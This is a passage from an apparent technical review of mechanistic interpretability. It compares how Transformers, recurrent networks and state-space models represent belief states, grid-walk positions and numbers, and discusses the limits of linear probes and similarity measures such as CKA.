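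The standard example, a process called Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. In one version, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits the symbol that matches its state (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.6, and each of the other two symbols with probability 0.2.

Before the first symbol, the belief is 1/3 for each state. If the first symbol is A, the belief becomes 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the next symbol is B, the update first accounts for a possible move between states and then weights each state by how likely it is to emit B.

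| Step | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after A | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| After a possible move | 0.480 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| Times the probability of B | 0.096 | 0.156 | 0.052 |
| Divided by the total, 0.304 | 0.316 | 0.513 | 0.171 |

In general, if η is the current belief, written as a row, and z is the new symbol, the update is

η′ = ηT⁽ᶻ⁾ / (ηT⁽ᶻ⁾**1**).

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ᶻ⁾ is the probability of moving from one given state to another and emitting z. The **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is a total, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one.

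Because the three probabilities sum to one, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The beliefs for all possible sequences form a fractal in this triangle. Researchers call this pattern the belief geometry of the process.

### The belief geometry in a Transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a four-layer Transformer on a version of Mess3 with less uncertainty. They fitted a linear probe, one that predicts numbers instead of classes, from the residual stream after the last layer to the three probabilities of the belief. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. When they shuffled the beliefs between sequences before fitting, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the linear map could not have created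 the pattern by itself.

Mess3 alone can't show that the network represents more than its next prediction. In the version worked through above, the probability that the next symbol is A equals 0.26 + 0.22p, where p is the belief in state 1. The same formula holds for the other two symbols and states. The three next-symbol probabilities therefore determine the belief, and the network has to produce those probabilities anyway.

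In the second process that Shai and colleagues used, Random-Random-XOR, many of the 36 belief states give the same next-symbol probabilities. The process emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the network must still retain the first bit in some form to predict the third.

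Shai and colleagues could not recover these beliefs well with a linear map from any single layer, but they could when they joined the activations of all layers into one long vector. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, and matched distances between next-symbol predictions with an R² of 0.31. The network therefore represented distinctions that made no difference to its next prediction.

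The last layer can lose those distinctions because it only has to supply the next prediction. Later positions can still get the missing information by attending to earlier layers. A recurrent network has no such route, so its memory must carry everything that matters for the future. This explains why the belief may be missing from a Transformer's last layer, but not why no single layer has all of it. The outputs of different layers can overlap in the residual stream. A linear map that receives several layers at once can subtract one from the next to isolate what each one added, which may be why joining them helps. An ordinary layer profile tests each layer separately, so it would suggest that the network never represents the belief.

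Accurate prediction doesn't require a linear representation. Shai and colleagues cite a Transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly, even though its belief states can't be read out linearly. The linear geometry therefore resulted from training rather than being required by the task. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses this geometry to make its predictions.

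Longer training brings the representation closer to the ideal, but may not make it exact. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 Transformers on Mess3 for ten times as many steps as Shai and colleagues. Prediction error and probe error both kept falling. In one run that continued for ten times longer still, the probe error eventually rose a little and then began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was settling on a representation close to the exact belief, since a Transformer of finite size can't compute the belief exactly. This explanation is tentative because only one run was that long.

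### The same beliefs in other architectures

In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) compared Transformers, LSTMs, GRUs and plain recurrent networks. They used Mess3 and two processes that no finite-state hidden Markov model can generate. Mathematics from quantum theory and its generalizations describes the optimal predictions for these two processes with only a few numbers.

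All the architectures learned to represent these compact beliefs. In Transformers and LSTMs, the angles between pairs of recovered beliefs matched the theory with an R² of at least 0.99 on all three processes. Networks with random weights fitted much worse, so the result came from training, not just from probing a large number of activations.

This is the clearest evidence that different architectures can make the same information linearly readable, but it doesn't establish in which layers they do so. For the main comparison, Riechers and colleagues joined the activations from all layers before fitting the map, so the result doesn't show differences in depth. They reported errors by layer for one of the processes, and the errors generally fell towards the later layers in both the Transformer and the LSTM. They also measured the angles after applying the map, so two networks could get the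 same score even if their activations differed in every way the map ignores.

The design makes some agreement between architectures likely. Every sequence has exactly one best prediction, and on Mess3 that prediction determines the belief. Any two networks that predict almost perfectly must therefore contain the same information near the output, whatever their architecture. A task with many acceptable answers, such as summarizing an article, would leave networks more freedom to differ.

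Architecture matters more when the rules of the process change from one sequence to the next. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) generated a new hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols for every sequence, and put a description of it at the start. The network had to read this description and then apply the right update. Transformers and Mamba learned to do this accurately, but LSTMs did not, despite having more parameters. The activations in Mamba's last layer formed five clusters, one for each hidden state.

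Agarwal and colleagues conclude that LSTMs can't update beliefs about a hidden state that changes over time. That is too broad, because the LSTMs that Riechers and colleagues trained on Mess3 did update such beliefs. Those networks could learn one update rule and store it in their weights. The LSTMs that failed had to take a new rule from the input and keep using it throughout the sequence, which may be what they couldn't learn to do.

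### How attention approximates the update

The exact belief update goes through the symbols in order, revising the previous belief at each one, whereas attention processes all positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a Transformer handles this mismatch. They trained single-layer Transformers on many versions of Mess3 and examined the residual stream after attention and again after the MLP.

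Attention treats each symbol as separate evidence. Let π be the belief before any symbols, b(z) the belief after seeing only the symbol z, and m the probability of moving to each of the other states. The sum that attention produces is then approximately

r = π + Σ (1 − 3m)ⁿ (b(zₜ₋ₙ) − π), summed over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on,

where zₜ₋ₙ is the symbol n places back. Each symbol pulls the belief towards the corner of the triangle that it favours. The pull weakens with distance because the hidden state may have changed since then. With m = 0.15, as in the worked example, it shrinks to 55% of its previous strength with every step back.

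For A followed by B, this formula gives 0.347, 0.527 and 0.127, fairly close to the exact belief of 0.316, 0.513 and 0.171. But after a long run of As, it gives 0.93 for state 1, while the exact belief never rises above 0.82. The sum overstates the evidence because it doesn't account for the information already provided by the earlier As.

The trained networks matched this account in detail. Attention weights depended almost entirely on distance rather than on which symbols were present. The vectors that attention moved between positions pointed towards the three corners of a triangle. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that resembled the formula's predictions and differed from the true belief geometry. The resemblance was closest when each state favoured its symbol only moderately. The MLP then transformed this fractal into the true geometry, but Piotrowski and colleagues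 don't have a full description of how it does so.

Piotrowski and colleagues call the final geometry independent of architecture because it follows from the data-generating process alone. The geometry after attention depends on both that process and the way attention adds up separate contributions. A recurrent network can apply the exact update one symbol at a time, so it doesn't need this intermediate form. Piotrowski and colleagues trained only Transformers, so the evidence that other architectures reach the same final geometry comes from separate work, such as that of Riechers and colleagues.

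The account also predicts when a Transformer needs a second attention head. If m is greater than 1/3, the factor 1 − 3m is negative, so a symbol's effect must change sign with every step back, but attention weights can't be negative. As predicted, Transformers with one head represented the beliefs poorly in this case, while those with two heads did well. One head supplied the positive contributions and the other the negative ones. Standard Mamba has trouble with parity for a similar reason.

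### A process made of five parts

The belief state for Mess3 has only two dimensions. Shai and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the belief state for a realistic board game or for natural language would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could represent it only in compressed form.

A network could compress its beliefs by treating the world as several independent parts. Suppose there are two independent processes, each with two hidden states, and the network believes they are in their first states with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6. These two numbers determine the probabilities of all four combinations of states (0.48, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08). A factored code stores only the two numbers, while a joint code needs three to store the combined probabilities, since the fourth follows from the rest.

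The number of dimensions saved by a factored code grows quickly with the number of parts. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, built a process from five independent parts, each with a two-dimensional belief. A factored code needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while a joint code needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242. At each step, the network received one of 432 tokens that stood for the combined output of all five parts, and nothing in the token indicated that there were parts.

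The researchers counted how many directions accounted for 95% of the variation in the networks' activations to see which code the networks used. A joint code would need about 136 directions.

| Network | Width | Directions for 95% of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 120 | 11 |
| Plain recurrent network | 32 | about 10 |
| Plain recurrent network | 64 | about 16 |
| LSTM | 32 | more than 10, similar to the recurrent network of width 64 |

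Linear probes could recover the beliefs about all five parts in every network. The small networks are weak evidence for a preference because a network with 32 or 64 dimensions can't hold 136 independent directions. The larger ones are more informative. A Transformer of width 480 still used the factored code, and a plain recurrent network of width 256 stayed much closer to it than to the joint code. Recurrent networks spread their variation over more directions than Transformers did, and Shai and colleagues leave open whether this comes from the architecture's preferences or from the training process.

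They also tested Transformers on data for which a factored code loses information, by replacing up to half of the tokens with random ones. The random tokens aren't marked, and a genuine token is informative about all five parts at once, so beliefs about the parts become correlated. At every noise level, the Transformers compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. At higher noise levels, the activations later expanded to more dimensions and the predictions improved. A network's representation can therefore depend on how long it has trained as well as on its task and architecture.

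### Random walks on a grid

Two networks can organize their activations differently even when the same information can be read from both. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) measures this difference. The data are 20-step random walks on a square grid, where each step goes left, right, up or down and the walk must end at a predetermined point. A network receives up to eight steps and predicts the next one.

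The best prediction depends on the walker's position and the time left. If the walk has to return to its start and the walker is two squares to the right with 12 steps left, it moves left with probability 0.34, right with 0.17, and up or down with 0.24 each. Position and time are enough to predict the rest of the walk. The next-step probabilities contain less information, because a walker at the target is equally likely to go in any direction whether it has 18 steps left or 12. The researchers also created versions with two possible endpoints and with obstacles.

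In the Transformers, the first attention layer averaged all the moves so far with almost equal weights. After right, right and up, for example, the average is 2/3 to the right and 1/3 up. The same layer supplied a measure of elapsed time. The averaging is much like what Bhattamishra and colleagues described for Dyck depth.

After this step, Transformers trained on different versions of the walk had similar representations. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the networks that had learned their task well, CKA was 0.95 to 0.97 across versions. The MLP then turned this common representation into the next-step probabilities for each version, and the similarity dropped sharply, from 0.82 to 0.43 for one pair of versions.

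The researchers trained 60 recurrent networks on the same walks, using LSTMs and GRUs with one or two layers and five different widths. Even the worst, a very small LSTM trained on the version with obstacles, had a prediction loss only 0.25% above the optimum, and most were far closer. Linear probes recovered position and time almost perfectly from all but the narrowest networks.

The difference appeared when a probe predicted the activations from position and time, rather than the reverse. Position and time explained 86% to 99% of the variation in the Transformers' activations just after attention. They explained only 48% to 79% in the recurrent networks, so those activations also varied in other ways. CKA between the two families was about 0.5 to 0.7 on the versions without obstacles and lower on those with obstacles. The recurrent networks closely resembled one another, whatever their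 width, depth or type.

One likely reason is that a recurrent network's memory has to carry the position forward to the next step and, in the top layer, also supply the next prediction. A Transformer can gather the moves again at every step and use its MLP to make the prediction. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the first layer of a two-layer recurrent network had activations with much the same shape as those of the second, even though it doesn't supply the prediction directly.

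The low similarity also depends partly on where the researchers measured it. The Transformer's activations before attention, after attention and after the MLP differ considerably from one another, and an LSTM or GRU has no obvious counterpart to the point between attention and the MLP. The walks are also simpler than Mess3 in that the moves reveal the walker's exact position, so there is no hidden state to infer. A similar comparison on Mess3, with probes in both directions at each layer, would show whether recurrent networks also mix the belief with other information when the state is uncertain.

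## Information that is present but not linearly readable

Most of the evidence so far comes from linear probes. If two networks with different architectures store the same information in different formats, a linear probe may detect it in one and miss it in the other. Their layer profiles would then differ even if both networks had the information at the same depth.

In a Transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello, the accuracy of linear probes depends on how the pieces are labelled. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes could tell black pieces from white ones only 62% to 75% of the time. When the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead, accuracy reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. Converting one label into the other only requires knowing whose turn it is. But the turn usually passes after every move,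 so a piece that stays black keeps switching between "mine" and "yours". This makes the conversion a form of parity, which a linear probe can't compute.

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) give one reason to expect linear formats in a Transformer. Its output layer is a linear map, as is the step in which attention copies content from one position to another, so whatever these maps extract must lie along directions that stay the same across contexts. To test this, they trained a two-layer Transformer on division modulo 97 with a small MLP in place of the linear output layer. The network reached about 95% accuracy on new problems, while a linear probe on the same vectors reached about 20%. With some other seeds, the network arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded. The argument covers only information that a linear map reads. The MLPs inside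 a Transformer can use a nonlinear format, so its intermediate results don't have to be linear.

### Numbers in four architectures

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares how different architectures represent numbers. Fu and colleagues pretrained a Transformer, a Gated DeltaNet, a Mamba-2 and an LSTM on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. The LSTM has 232 million parameters, and the other models have just under 320 million each. Every whole number from 0 to 999 is a single token, with its own vector in the embedding table that supplies the network's input. Fu and colleagues probed these vectors rather than the hidden layers, so their main results concern the format in which numbers are encoded, not the depth at which information appears.

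Let e(n) be the vector for the number n. As n runs from 0 to 999, each coordinate of e(n) traces a curve, and a Fourier transform splits the curve into waves that repeat at different intervals. A spike at period 10 means the wave that repeats every ten numbers is unusually strong, as it would be if the vectors depended on the last digit.

All four networks had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. So did every pretrained model that Fu and colleagues examined, including older word vectors such as GloVe. The spikes appeared even when they replaced each vector with the number's frequency in the training text, probably because writers favor round numbers.

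To test whether a network had organized its numbers by remainder, Fu and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict n mod T, the remainder when n is divided by T. For T = 10 this is the last digit, so 347 gives 7. They report Cohen's κ, which here equals chance-normalized accuracy times 100. They trained each probe on nine tenths of the numbers and tested it on the rest. This split is essential because the table has only 1,000 vectors in 1,024 dimensions, so a linear probe could fit almost any labels in its training set.

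Fu and colleagues call the shared spikes "spectral convergence" and the linear separation of remainders "geometric convergence".

### Why a spike is not enough

Fu and colleagues proved that a spike at period T is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to read n mod T. They group the numbers into T classes by remainder and add up the strength of the waves at frequencies 1/T, 2/T and so on up to (T − 1)/T. This total, Φ, measures how far apart the classes' average vectors are. If Φ is zero, the averages coincide, and a logistic regression probe, the kind they used, learns nothing.

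(A hand-picked cut-off can occasionally still beat chance. If three even numbers have the values −1, −1 and 2, and three odd ones have 1, 1 and −2, both averages are 0, but a cut-off at 0 sorts four of the six correctly.)

To prove that a spike is not sufficient, they built an embedding that consists of a single value. Write n = r + mT, where r is the remainder and m is the number of complete blocks of T below n. The embedding is

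e(n) = Ar + Bm.

A sets the distance between the class averages and therefore the size of Φ. B spreads out the numbers within each class without changing Φ. The table uses T = 10 and A = 5.

| n | r | m | e(n) with B = 0.03 | e(n) with B = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 15.00 | 15 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 20.00 | 20 |
| 13 | 3 | 1 | 15.03 | 65 |
| 14 | 4 | 1 | 20.03 | 70 |
| 993 | 3 | 99 | 17.97 | 4,965 |
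| 994 | 4 | 99 | 22.97 | 4,970 |

Φ is the same for B = 0.03 and B = 50. With B = 0.03, numbers ending in 3 lie between 15 and 17.97, those ending in 4 lie between 20 and 22.97, and nine cut-offs separate the ten digits perfectly. With B = 50, e(n) increases with n, so the last digits run from 0 to 9 a hundred times along the line. A linear probe can divide the line into at most ten intervals, one for each digit, and therefore gets at most 109 of the 1,000 numbers right.

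The last digit is still present when B = 50. Dividing e(n) by 50 leaves a remainder of five times the last digit, so a suitable nonlinear probe could read it.

In a network with many dimensions, a linear probe can choose the direction in which the classes differ most compared with the spread inside each class. If λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest variances within classes, and N is the count of numbers, the best ratio of between-class to within-class variance satisfies

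Φ/(N(T − 1)λ_max) ≤ best ratio ≤ Φ/(Nλ_min).

For the LSTM, λ_max was 8,569 times λ_min. With T = 10, the upper limit is therefore about 77,000 times the lower one, so the size of the spike is a very poor guide to what a probe can read. The LSTM had a larger Φ than the Transformer, but its best ratio was about a hundred times smaller.

### Architecture, optimizer and residual connections

The table gives κ for the last digit under two optimizers, the procedures that adjust the weights during training.

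| Network | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |

The ranking of the architectures depends on the optimizer. The Transformer scored highest among the models trained with Muon, while Mamba-2 scored highest among those trained with AdamW. Fu and colleagues trained the LSTM with AdamW, and it scored near zero for every remainder.

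Fu and colleagues attribute the LSTM's failure to its architecture, not its capacity, because an LSTM with 4 layers did no better or worse than one with 12. A larger LSTM might still succeed. Theirs had 101 million parameters outside the embedding table, compared with 185 to 189 million in the other networks, and no normalization layers.

Adding residual connections to the 12-layer LSTM raised κ from chance to 39 for the last digit and to 85 for odd or even, compared with 85 and 96 for the Transformer trained with Muon. The ratio of λ_max to λ_min fell from 8,569 to 1,048. The network was still an LSTM with a nonlinear memory update, so much of the apparent gap between LSTMs and the other architectures came from residual connections, which any of these architectures can have. Jiang's LSTMs already had residual connections, so a lack of them can't explain why parity became readable so late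 in those networks.

The original LSTM's Fourier spectrum closely resembled that of the number frequencies, and Fu and colleagues suggest that its vectors captured little more than how common each number is. The vectors may therefore not have encoded the last digit, even nonlinearly.

In larger pretrained models, scores for the last digit don't separate Transformers from state-space models. GPT-2, three Llama models, DeepSeek-V3, Mamba-2.8B and Falcon-Mamba-7B all scored above 99. Scores for remainders after division by 3 varied widely, but not by architecture: 99.4 for Mamba-2.8B, 48.5 for Falcon-Mamba-7B, 73.7 for Llama-3.2-3B and 99.8 for Llama-3-8B. Fu and colleagues also probed a middle layer of seven of these models on numbers of up to six digits (those above 999 take two or three tokens), and κ for the last digit was again at least 98 in both families.

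### Training data and tokens

Changing the training text affected the scores as much as changing the architecture did. Fu and colleagues retrained the Transformer with Muon on altered versions of the text or limited which tokens it could process together.

| Change | κ, last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
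| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| Only 1 number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Text cut into windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | chance |

The spikes remained in every case, so number frequencies alone are enough to produce them. Linear separation requires more than number frequencies. Swapping numbers between texts, which keeps the sequences of numbers realistic but breaks their connection to the surrounding words, lowered the linear separation score by about two thirds. Networks that saw only one number at a time scored higher than this, but lower than networks that could also compare numbers with each other.

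Fu and colleagues then trained Transformers from scratch on addition alone. In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits, and the tokenizer split them into three-digit blocks. To add 347,912 and 128,305, for example, the network first has to add 912 and 305, write 217 and carry 1. Each block's sum wraps around at 1,000, so adding each pair of blocks is a problem in modular arithmetic. With both optimizers, the networks developed the same spikes and nearly perfect linear separation for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10.

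In the other version, every number and every sum was at most 999 and took one token, so nothing wrapped around. The networks' representations varied with the optimizer and the seed, and κ stayed near chance. Some of this variation may reflect incomplete learning, since only one of the two AdamW runs learned to add pairs it had not seen before.

A further experiment varied the tokens while keeping the task the same. On six-digit addition, networks developed the spikes and the linear separation when the tokenizer split numbers into blocks of three digits, but neither when most numbers were single tokens. Addition that wraps around does not always produce linear separation, though. Networks trained on addition in base 15 separated remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15, while those trained in base 16 separated none. Fu and colleagues' explanation is that 15 is the product of 3 and 5, which share no divisor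 greater than 1, while 16 cannot be split this way. As with the clock and pizza networks, networks can learn the same arithmetic without representing it in the same readable format.

### Storing a sequence by magnitude

An earlier study found a recurrent network that stored an entire sequence in a form that linear probes could not read. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. While repeating, the network received each of its outputs as its next input. GRUs of every size from 48 to 1,024 units repeated at least 95% of the sequences without error.

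The smallest networks marked each symbol's place in the sequence by its magnitude. Csordás and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which each symbol enters the memory at 0.4 times the size of the one before. For the sequence B A C, the memory is

h = B + 0.4A + 0.16C.

If A, B and C have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), then h is (0.4, 1, 0.16). The largest entry belongs to B, so the model outputs B. It then receives B as input and subtracts it, which leaves (0.4, 0, 0.16). Now A's entry is the largest, and after A is removed, only C remains. Later symbols can't outweigh the first, whose weight is 1, because 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 and so on adds up to less than 0.67. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

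No single direction isolates the second symbol. The table lists all three-symbol sequences of A and B, ordered by how much A the memory contains.

| Sequence | BBB | BBA | BAB | BAA | ABB | ABA | AAB | AAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of A | 0 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1 | 1.16 | 1.40 | 1.56 |
| Second symbol | B | B | A | A | B | B | A | A |

The amount of B is always 1.56 minus the amount of A, so it adds no information. A cut-off between 0.56 and 1 on the amount of A identifies the first symbol perfectly. The second symbol changes three times as the amount of A increases, much as the last digits did in e(n) with B = 50, so the best single cut-off gets only six of the eight sequences right.

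Csordás and colleagues tested which networks used this code by trying to replace symbols in the trained GRUs' memories and checking whether the networks then repeated the altered sequence. Two of their three methods assume a linear format, one with a separate set of directions for each symbol's position and the other with a separate set for each pair of neighboring symbols. The third adds the difference between the new symbol's vector and the old one's, scaled according to position. The table gives the share of successful replacements.

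| Units | Directions for single symbols | Directions for pairs | Scaled by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Only the scaled replacement worked in GRUs with 48 or 64 units. It also worked in the largest networks, which had separate directions for each position, but this doesn't show that they relied on magnitude. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the scaled replacement can imitate the large networks' linear code, because networks of all sizes close their gates in order as the sequence goes on. The small GRUs close all their gates gradually, so each new symbol enters at a smaller magnitude, while the large ones shut different units off sharply at different positions.

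Csordás and colleagues also trained 64-unit GRUs that did not receive their own outputs as inputs while repeating the sequence. A linear probe recovered 89% of the sequences from the memory of these networks, compared with 1% for the original GRUs of the same size. Without its outputs as inputs, a network can't easily peel off the layers, so it has to store the symbols in another way. The magnitude code therefore depends on the network's size and how it produces its answers, and is not a fixed trait of GRUs.

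The small GRUs also show the limits of Saurez and colleagues' argument. The GRUs' output layer is linear, but it only has to read one symbol at a time, so each later symbol can stay in a nonlinear format until the network has to output it.

Csordás and colleagues did not test other architectures, but they suspected that LSTMs would benefit from the same code. They noted that the code suits sequences recalled in order or in reverse, but not memories that a network must access in any order. A September 2026 survey by Lee and colleagues still lists the GRUs as a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent all features as directions.

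Later work on recurrent networks found that magnitude and direction can change together. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, trained small networks to repeat each input after a fixed delay. In the networks with a linear memory update, each step shrank and rotated the stored inputs, so that old ones spiraled towards zero. This shrinking made the network forget inputs it no longer needed, whereas the GRUs used magnitude to keep symbols in order.

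### Interpreting a failed probe

A failed linear probe shows that a linear map can't recover the chosen labels from the chosen vector. The same vector may give a different result with other labels, as it did in the Othello network. In Fu and colleagues' Transformer, too, a probe for the last digit reached a κ of 85.4, which corresponds to 87% accuracy. The last digit determines the remainder after division by 5, yet a probe trained directly on that remainder reached a κ of 63.5, or 71% accuracy. One likely reason is that numbers ending in 2 and numbers ending in 7 have the same remainder but form separate groups, which a linear probe has to cover with a single region.

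Researchers also underestimated how precisely language models represent the values of numbers. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) applied a linear map to each number's vector and matched the result against a fixed pattern of sine and cosine waves. This recovered the exact number almost perfectly in most of the models they tested, while a probe that predicted the value along a straight line did worse. The wave-based probe did poorly on OLMo 2 32B, although this model got only 0.05% of additions wrong. Its vectors presumably follow a pattern the probe was not designed to find. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extends the wave-based method to every layer of six models and treats the probe's accuracy as a lower bound on how well the models represent numbers.

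According to *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026), a linear probe tests whether information is in a format that a linear output layer can read, while a more flexible MLP probe tests whether it is present in some form. But a very flexible probe may compute the answer itself, as *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns. For example, an MLP probe could compute parity from a count of 1s before the network has done so. The linear probe is therefore more useful for locating the layer where the network completes this step.

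Nonlinear probes can also miss information that is present. On the GRUs with 64 units, an MLP probe recovered only 4% of the sequences, while a probe designed to extract one symbol at a time recovered 97%. Jiang's evidence that networks trained on bracket depth had lost the top of the stack rests partly on the failure of a nonlinear probe, so this result weakens it, but only slightly, because those networks' task did not require the missing information, whereas the GRUs' task required every symbol. Erasing only what a linear probe can read has a similar weakness, because a nonlinear trace may survive.

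When a linear probe succeeds on a Transformer and fails on a recurrent network, the recurrent network may lack the information or may store it in another format. If the network can still solve a task that requires the information, it must store that information somewhere, possibly in a memory that the probe did not read. Csordás and colleagues established the format in their GRUs by guessing a specific code, building a probe for it and editing the memory using that code. Even when the format is known, attributing the difference to the architecture would require changing one component at a time, as Fu and colleagues did with the LSTM's residual connections.

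## Similarity measurements between networks of different architecture

A similarity measure compares how two networks arrange the same set of inputs in their internal representations, so the researcher doesn't have to choose one quantity to test for in advance, as they would for a probe. But every measure ignores some differences and exaggerates others, and published comparisons of Transformers with recurrent or state-space models range from almost no similarity to almost complete agreement.

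### Three measures

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) comes from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Let X hold one network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each dimension, and let Y hold the other network's. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of XᵀY measures how strongly a dimension of one network varies together with a dimension of the other.

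Suppose the inputs have three independent features, a, b and c, each either +1 or −1, and the test set contains all eight combinations. One network stores (3a, b), which gives the activation matrix X, and another stores (a, 3b), which gives Y. After division by the number of inputs, XᵀY has 3 and 3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its squared entries add up to 18. XᵀX has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, so its Frobenius norm is √82, and YᵀY has the same norm. CKA is therefore 18/(√82 × √82) ≈ 0.22. The table compares this with other pairs.

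| First network | Second network | CKA | CKA after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | (b, a) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (a, b) | (a, c) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (3a, b) | (3a, c) | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| (3a, b) | (a, 3b) | 0.22 | 1.00 |

CKA doesn't change when a network's activations are rotated, reordered or uniformly rescaled, but it gives more weight to directions with more variance. The networks in the third row share only one of their two features and still score 0.99. Those in the last row hold the same information, and a linear probe would work equally well on both, yet they score 0.22. Whitening removes this weighting by rescaling the activations so that every direction has equal variance. But directions containing only noise then count as much as meaningful ones.

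For each input, nearest-neighbour overlap finds the k closest inputs in each network and calculates the share that the two lists have in common. If four of the ten nearest neighbours are the same, the score for that input is 0.4. The measure ignores the distances to those neighbours and the arrangement of all other inputs.

The third method compares individual features, which it finds with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small extra network that rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

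fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ),  x̂ = Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ.

Training the autoencoder brings x̂ close to x while penalizing large values of fᵢ, so most features are zero on any given token. Researchers then pair each feature in one network with the feature in the other that is active on the most similar set of tokens. The comparison leaves out how much variance each feature accounts for, how the features are arranged relative to each other, and anything the autoencoder fails to capture.

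### Similarity between networks that have not learned the task

*Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge*, presented at ICML 2026, compares two-layer Transformers, LSTMs and GRUs of matched capacity on five tasks from modular arithmetic, formal languages and associative recall. The study averages CKA between layers over eight seeds and also measures how similar networks of the same architecture are to one another.

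The two recurrent architectures were consistently more similar to each other than to the Transformer. The gap was especially large on Dyck-2, which uses strings with two types of bracket. On that task, a normalized index of convergence was 0.90 between the LSTM and the GRU but only 0.55 to 0.68 between the Transformer and either of them. The networks trained on grid walks showed the same pattern. On these five tasks, however, the Transformers performed substantially worse than the recurrent networks because all of them followed one fixed training procedure, so the index may overstate the effect of architecture.

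CKA between architectures also stayed moderate when all the networks performed near chance. Networks that haven't solved a task can't share a solution to it, so their similarity must have another source. It could come from receiving the same inputs, since any two networks that separate opening from closing brackets will arrange those inputs somewhat alike. The networks may also have learned the same unsuccessful shortcut. A moderate CKA is therefore evidence of a shared solution only if the networks perform well and their CKA is clearly higher than that of networks that failed.

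Limited capacity can also make networks look alike. In *Dogs aren't Cars*, a study of image models, the lowest-capacity models had the most similar representations under CKA. The study attributes this to these models having room only for what any competent classifier needs.

### The overall shape of the activations

Larger differences appear in released language models. In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) compared two Transformers (Pythia-1.4B and Falcon-7B), two state-space models (Mamba-1.4B and FalconMamba-7B) and Jamba2, a hybrid with 3 billion parameters. They collected about 500,000 residual-stream vectors per layer while the models processed educational web text.

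They first measured how evenly each layer uses its dimensions. One measure is the share of the variance along the single largest direction, the first principal component. Another is RankMe, which estimates the number of dimensions in effective use. If pᵢ is each singular value's share of their total, then

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Four directions with equal shares give a RankMe of 4. If one direction has a share of 97% and the other three have 1% each, RankMe falls to about 1.2.

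In the Transformers, the largest direction dominated the variance. The state-space models spread their variance more evenly and had a higher RankMe than Transformers of the same size, except at the final layers. In Jamba2, RankMe dropped and the largest direction's share of the variance rose after each attention layer. The Mamba layers that followed gradually reversed both changes. This is good evidence that the type of layer causes the difference, because both types are in one network, trained on the same data.

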